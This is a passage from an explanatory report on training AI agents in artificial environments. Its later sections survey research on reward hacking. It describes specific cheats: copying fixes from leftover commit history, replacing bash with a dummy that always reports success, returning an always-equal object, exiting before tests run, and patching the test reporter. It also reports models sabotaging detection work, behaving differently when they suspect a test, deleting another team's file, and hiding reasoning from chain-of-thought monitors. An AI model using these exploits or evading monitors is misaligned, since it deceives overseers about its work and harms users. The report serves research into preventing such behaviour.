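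| Test and model size | Untrained | Simulated by GPT-5 | Real code, grader reads only the transcript | Real code, grader also checks the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 51.9 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 39.0 |

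Real code with a full check beat simulation every time, but when the grader couldn't look at the database, real code did no better than simulation on average. Much of the value of running real software may therefore come from the reliable record it gives the grader of what the agent did.

Some faults of simulators are easy to repair. If an agent issues the same command in two attempts at a task and gets different answers, one attempt may succeed by luck, and GRPO will reward it. The system in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* avoids this by storing each answer and reusing it when the same command is repeated in that task. Simulating everything creates a harder problem. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes a system in which an 8-billion-parameter model writes the tasks, simulates the user and the tools, and judges the result. This is very cheap, but if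 the model is wrong about how refunds work, it will probably make the same mistake in all four roles.

### Which tasks, and how often

If the mix of tasks in testing differs from the mix in real use, it can mislead a developer about how well an agent will perform, even when the environment's software has no errors. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of simple expense claims and 40% of complicated ones. If nine in ten claims are simple during testing, it scores 89.5%. If only half are simple at the company that buys it, it succeeds 67.5% of the time, 22 points lower.

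A training set needs at least some tasks of every important kind, but not in the same proportions as the real job. The model learns little from its hundredth simple claim, so a developer should include a larger share of complicated claims than real employees submit. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists simplified problems and a limited range of scenarios among the main reasons agents trained in synthetic environments fail outside them.

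One comparison suggests that the choice of tasks can matter more than the quality of the software. EnvScaler, a rival system, has more broken tasks than AgentWorldModel, and the same two inspecting models judged that bugs blocked about half of EnvScaler's tasks. Yet an 8-billion-parameter model trained with EnvScaler scored 39.4% on τ²-bench, against 33.5% for one trained with AgentWorldModel. EnvScaler starts from existing collections of tasks, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its tasks overlapped with the test. On BFCLv3, the EnvScaler model's score fell from 53.8 to 36.8.

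The wording of tasks also matters. According to *EnvFactory*, synthetic requests tend to read like a series of instructions: create a report called Lisbon, add the hotel under travel, attach the receipt, submit. An agent can follow these steps without deciding what an expense report needs, but it would have to work that out itself if the request were only "Do my expenses".

### Users who are too helpful

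Developers usually have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how realistic this is. It compares 31 simulated users with 451 people recruited to play airline and shop customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, using the same agent and automatic grader throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, and reached 77.8% with the most helpful one.

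In the transcripts, about 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, which simulated customers. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. A real customer might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated one gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. People also complained when the agent went wrong, while simulated customers tended to try something else. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found that simulated users were politer than human ones and more inclined to ask questions.

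This is strong evidence that simulated users make tests too easy, but it is less direct about training, since nobody trained the agent in either study. Still, it's hard to see how an expense agent could learn to ask about a missing receipt from users who never leave one out. The human customers were paid volunteers playing a part, and customers with their own money at stake may be less patient.

Better simulated users are hard to make. Zhou and colleagues tried giving a model instructions based on what they had learned about human customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale. Four models built to imitate users did worse than most ordinary ones, partly because they couldn't keep to their roles. Varying the simulated users might help with tone and patience, but it won't supply behavior that no model produces.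 For that, developers need to use recordings of real conversations or train on live users, as Cursor does.

### What the grader accepts

A grader's error rate enters the bound only once per attempt, but it can be large. A grader that is wrong a third of the time adds as much to the bound as a 0.8% error at each of 50 steps.

For coding, the best evidence is the METR study behind Reed's complaint about SWE-bench. METR asked maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review changes written by AI agents as they would any other contribution. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject human fixes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The agents in the study also couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would. The study therefore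 shows that the tests didn't separate acceptable code from the rest, but not that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. If 32 of 64 training attempts pass such tests and maintainers would accept only 16 of those 32, GRPO still reinforces all 32 equally.

In customer service, too, graders and customers disagree in both directions. Zhou and colleagues asked their human customers whether the agent had done what they wanted. Of the conversations that τ-bench's grader passed, the customers rated 33% as failures or only partly successful. Of those it failed, they rated 70.6% as successful. Customers can also be wrong, since an employee may be happy with an expense report that the finance department later sends back. But the grader compares the final database with a single expected result, so it can't recognise other acceptable solutions.

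Combining methods of judging an agent's work seems to help. Wang and colleagues compared a model that read the transcript, a program that checked the database, and a model that read both the transcript and the program's findings. Their 8-billion-parameter agent scored 55.5, 60.0 and 65.9 on BFCLv3 when trained with each method, respectively. The program alone was too rigid for software with bugs, because it counted failures caused by the environment against the agent.

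A copy of a website can be preferable to the live site because attempts can be graded more reliably. On live sites, the Microsoft team behind *Fara-1.5* needed a model to judge each attempt from what happened on screen. In a copy, they could compare the database before and after the attempt, and they found that this made the grades less noisy. *Fara-1.5* therefore recommends using a synthetic version of a task whenever one is possible.

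### Length and interruptions

There is much less evidence on task length, although the bound suggests that it should matter a great deal. All three sizes of the Fara model succeeded less often on longer attempts, but length may not have caused the failures, since harder tasks also take more steps. In AgentWorldModel, a strong agent needed a median of six steps per task and had a limit of 20, so a model trained there gets no practice at tasks nearly as long as an 80-step expense claim.

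In long tasks, the harness also has to shorten or summarise the history when it no longer fits in the context window. An agent that has never worked from a summary may handle one badly, as the experiment with three-turn histories suggests. So developers who want agents to work for a whole day should probably train them with the same summarising method that customers will use.

Interruptions are fairly easy to add. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine Slack, a browser and a code editor, where a colleague can ask for a change when the agent is halfway through a task. An expense environment could log the agent out at a random moment, or have another receipt arrive after it has submitted the report. The task needn't take three days, because a program can move its clock forward while the agent waits for the manager. Training the same agent with and without such interruptions would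 show how much they matter, and the experiments wouldn't cost much.

### What to pay for

A close copy of Slack costs about $300,000, as much as 15 simple website copies at $20,000 each or 300 tasks at $1,000 each. Generated environments without a visual interface cost far less. Wang and colleagues spent about $57 on model fees for every 100 environments.

Some programs can themselves run in a container, so developers don't have to choose between accuracy and price. Google owns its spreadsheet and email programs and can train on them directly. Other labs can make agreements with software companies, which know their own products' unusual cases better than a supplier working from screenshots. Barber and Denain mention partnerships between OpenAI and Shopify and between Anthropic and the biology software company Benchling, though the extent to which these include building environments isn't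 public.

When a lab does have to build a copy, the experiments give little reason to spend most of the money on appearance. Agents coped with different layouts and missing advertisements, and variety can prepare them for new designs and harnesses. But variety is a poor substitute for a correct grader. If a hundred environments all accept illegible receipts, the agent will learn that illegible receipts are fine. Variety also can't replace a type of task or a kind of user that is missing from every environment.

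A lab with $300,000 to spend on environments for expense reports would probably do better to spend $100,000 on five plain copies of different finance programs, each with a working database, than to buy one excellent copy. It could spend the other $200,000 on awkward claims, on people who have filed expenses to play the employee, and on finance staff to check what the grader accepts. One excellent copy would make more sense if nearly all the agent's customers used the same program and its rules were hard to learn from other programs.

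## What agents wrongly learn from artificial environments

Training reinforces whatever earned the score, so an agent can learn bad habits as well as skills. The best-documented bad habit is reward hacking, getting a high score without doing what the task's author intended. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

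### The fix that was already in the repository

Suppose whoever packaged the date library forgot to delete its later history. The container then includes the maintainer's fix for the 29 February bug, a few commits after the version the agent is working on. An agent that lists every commit will find the fix and can copy it. The code works and passes the hidden test, but the agent has practised looking up the answer, which won't help with a customer's new bug that nobody has fixed yet. Barber and Denain mention models doing this on SWE-bench Verified. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination, because the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the task imitates.

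Suppose the model makes 64 attempts. In 63 of them it tries to fix the bug itself, succeeding 19 times, and in the other it copies the fix. With 20 passes out of 64, GRPO gives each pass an advantage of +1.48 and each failure −0.67. The copied answer therefore gets +1.48, while the other 63 attempts average −0.02 because most of them failed, so the update favors copying the fix over working it out. Copying also takes the same few commands in every repository with this flaw, whereas each real fix is different, so the updates for copying add up across tasks.

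A toy calculation shows how quickly this could spread. Assume that copying always works, that honest attempts keep succeeding 30% of the time, and that each update raises the log-odds of copying by a tenth of the gap between the two average advantages:

| Updates | Attempts that copy | Score the lab sees | Attempts that fix the bug honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 31% | 30% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 35% | 28% |
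| 20 | 23% | 46% | 23% |
| 30 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 40 | 88% | 92% | 3% |

Someone who watched only the score would think the training was going very well. In a real run, the model might also get better at solving tasks honestly, which would slow the spread of copying. But the more it copies, the fewer honest attempts it has to learn from.

Agents also find exploits that nobody planned for. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) built one environment whose tests a model couldn't overwrite or special-case, and expected cheating to take real thought. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b learned to cheat by replacing bash, the program that runs typed commands, with a dummy that always reports success.

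Like skills, these habits transfer unevenly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models got better at using the others whether or not anyone asked them to hack, but Qwen models did so only when asked.

A model can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a model learned to cheat when as little as 1% of its fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and that reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it beyond the original kind of task. Developers who fine-tune on another model's successful attempts run this risk, because the grader may have passed some attempts that cheated.

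Cheating can even spread between agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

### Anthropic's experiment

A model that only cheats on unit tests is a nuisance. In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence of something worse, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. "Emergent misalignment" is the field's term for harmful conduct that spreads from a narrow kind of training to unrelated situations. The experiment went as follows:

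1. The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about three ways to cheat. In one version they trained it on synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that described the cheats. In the other they put the descriptions in its prompt.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own production training, chosen because the cheats worked there. The model could return an object that claims to equal anything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changes how the testing tool reports results.
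3. They tested the model on six sets of questions and scenarios that had nothing to do with passing unit tests.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores on the misalignment tests rose sharply, though nobody had trained it to be misaligned. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding malicious aims in about half of its responses. It also cooperated with people who had harmful plans. When working in Claude Code on a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

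After ordinary safety training on human preferences with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. For inoculation prompting, the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but misalignment fell by 75–90%. Anthropic has since begun using the technique in training Claude.

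The usual explanation is that if a model cheats when it believes cheating is wrong, the update may strengthen a general tendency to do wrong, but if the model has permission, the update needn't do so. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the extra line as tying the bad behavior to a prompt that users will never send.

### What happened when others tried it

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because they have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) ran a close replication with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When their prompts described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat. With synthetic documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models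 didn't.

Misalignment followed much less reliably than in Anthropic's study. In the version with synthetic documents, the worst model misbehaved in 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. Most of that came from one test, which checks whether a model will frame a colleague. The model misbehaved in 65% of cases on that test and in about 2.4% on average across the other five. In two of the four models, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than practising it.

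Yudelson and Ivanov removed the documents and the hints. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments and let the models discover the exploits themselves. Both came to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. They also cheated more in some environments they had never seen, mostly ones that resembled the training environments. But misalignment on Anthropic's six tests stayed at about zero. The researchers then tried to provoke it by telling the models during training that cheating was evil and forbidden. The models obeyed briefly, then went back to cheating, and their scores on the misalignment tests still didn't change.

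The models probably aren't the reason, since both became misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a set of tricks, while a model trained on documents about "reward hacking" may learn to treat it as a single trait of a bad character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too focused on software. One reader replied that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had failed and gone unpublished, in which case the published studies overstate how often it happens. Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which cheating during training led to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

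Reward hacking reliably spreads to similar tasks, but only sometimes to a model's broader behavior. Skills followed roughly the same pattern in the controlled experiments on transfer.

The evidence on inoculation is also mixed. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models cheated in nearly 100% of training attempts with an inoculation prompt and almost never once the researchers removed it. On two tests, Golechha and colleagues saw the most misalignment in models that had received inoculation prompts, the opposite of Anthropic's result, but they agree that their rates were too low and noisy to conclude much from. Even when inoculation works, a model that cheats in 99% of its attempts gets almost no practice at fixing bugs, which the misalignment scores don't measure.

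### Knowing that it's a test

Agents can also learn to recognise artificial settings. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed an early version of OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of its attempts at such tests at the start and 20.6% by the end, although it hadn't trained on them. It also reasoned more about graders and hidden checks in general, including on ordinary engineering tasks, and in some environments this happened without its reasoning getting longer.

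Later models treat situations as tests more often. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, puts the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 54–80%. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure, which draws on the model's internal activity as well as its words and counts only cases where treating the situation as a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts met this standard, up from 32–36% for three earlier Claude models, but criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

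In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice put Claude models in an environment with a tempting shortcut, then repeated the test with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the line was added.

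If those rates held generally, a developer could badly underestimate how often a model cheats. A model that recognised 80% of tests and treated everything else as real would cheat in about 12% of tests (0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%), but 34% of the time in real use.

Training in environments can cause this kind of split. A model that behaves well because it cares about the user and one that behaves well because it expects a grader to check will get the same scores, so the updates can't favor the first over the second. They differ only where the model thinks nobody is checking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart:

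1. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain style of code and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other set reverses this.
2. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks, with no mention of graders.
3. They measured how much more often each copy used the style that it believed graders rewarded.

During o3's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly sided with the grader. Late in training, whether it broke a promise to its supervisor also depended heavily on which behavior it believed graders rewarded. In another case, when a user asked a model for a random odd number, it answered 4 because stray metadata suggested that a grader wanted even numbers.

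Højmark and colleagues also tested Redwood Research's reward-hacking version of GPT-OSS-120b. The gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A model can therefore learn to strongly favor what graders reward without developing the malicious character that Anthropic saw.

Safety training doesn't clearly remove the habit of reasoning about graders. On an impossible coding task, the share of o3's attempts that contained reasoning about graders or oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the late training version and the released model. On a task that tempted it to falsify logs, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about graders on this task or only stopped writing about them.

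In actual use, models seem to rarely reason that they are being tested. Reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These low rates are reassuring, but they provide little evidence about how models behave when they don't expect a test.

### Treating a real system as practice

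The opposite mistake, treating a real system as an exercise, may be more dangerous. In training, an agent's files, colleagues and customers are nearly always fake, and engineers throw the container away afterwards. An agent that has learned this could be careless with a real system that looks like an exercise. Claude broke into real systems in Anthropic's four misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, but testers had told it the systems were simulated, so those cases don't show that training alone would produce the mistake. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

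Less dramatic carelessness is probably more common. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, without telling anyone. In most coding environments, the agent is the only user, so it has no reason there to check whether a file belongs to someone else.

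Faulty environments might also teach agents to blame working software for their own mistakes. If a copied website has buttons that do nothing, an agent may learn that failures are usually the software's fault. This is a conjecture, and the person who proposed it doubted that it was the main explanation for the failures they had seen. It is plausible enough to test, given that the inspecting models found bugs in most of AgentWorldModel's environments. A developer could train one copy of a model in the buggy environments and another in repaired ones, then give both a working program and compare how often they wrongly report bugs.

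### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by a company that tests AI security, gives the broadest public comparison. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Some of the results are:

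| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences among the best scores mean little. A model that cheated in only one scenario would score 0.8% if it did so in a fifth of its runs there, and 4% if it did so in all of them. The difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to come from a single scenario.

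OpenAI and Anthropic may owe their scores partly to better graders in their training environments, but the figures aren't enough to establish this. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer alone doesn't explain much of the variation. A lab could also lower its score by training directly against cheating, even with leaky environments. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* raises this possibility about Anthropic and notes that outsiders can't check it.

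A model might also recognise the scenarios. peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on another set of tempting environments, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Elsewhere, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The two models have the same score on Gray Swan's test, so the result depends heavily on the scenarios. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, and that GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time.

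Testing whether environments cause the spread would require an experiment that only a developer can run at full scale. The developer would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with the original graders and one with repaired graders, and have Gray Swan test both.

### Repairing the graders

The most direct remedy is to close the loopholes. Reflection deletes later history, which removes the future-commits exploit, and running the grader in a separate container would probably have defeated the exploit that replaced the bash program. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results support this approach, since a model that never learned to cheat didn't become misaligned. But a founder quoted by Barber and Denain said that a robust grader takes "many many iterations", and training covers far more attempts than any tester can check. If an exploit turns up once in a million attempts, a tester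 who reads 1,000 transcripts has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. A run the size of Reflection's, with 100 million rollouts, would produce it about 100 times and reward it each time.

Auditing therefore has to continue during training. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI used a second model to read a frontier agent's reasoning as it trained, which exposed hacks and bugs that engineers could then patch. GPT-4o could do this effectively despite being much weaker than the agent. Such monitoring works only while the agent writes down what it is doing. Golechha and colleagues saw models reason as if they were solving a problem honestly and then submit a hack, more often when the penalty for drifting from the reference model was stronger. Penalising the agent for suspicious thoughts could teach it to hide them.

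Another kind of audit uses deliberately planted loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds exploits to a well-known set of command-line tasks. A program can detect when these exploits are used, so no person or model has to judge each transcript. This reliably measures how often the planted exploits are used, though a model could avoid those and still find others.

The case for more realistic settings is mostly theoretical so far. An agent that can't tell practice from real use has to behave the same way in both, so if it learned to be careful in practice, it would also be careful in real use. But even a perfect copy of an office has a grader, and o3 reasoned about hidden checks whether or not it had realized it was being tested. Realism also doesn't fix a grader that ignores damage. For the shared file store, a builder could add a second team that needs its files and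 have the grader fail any attempt that deletes them. This would cost much less than building a more realistic copy, and it would give the agent a reason to check before deleting files.
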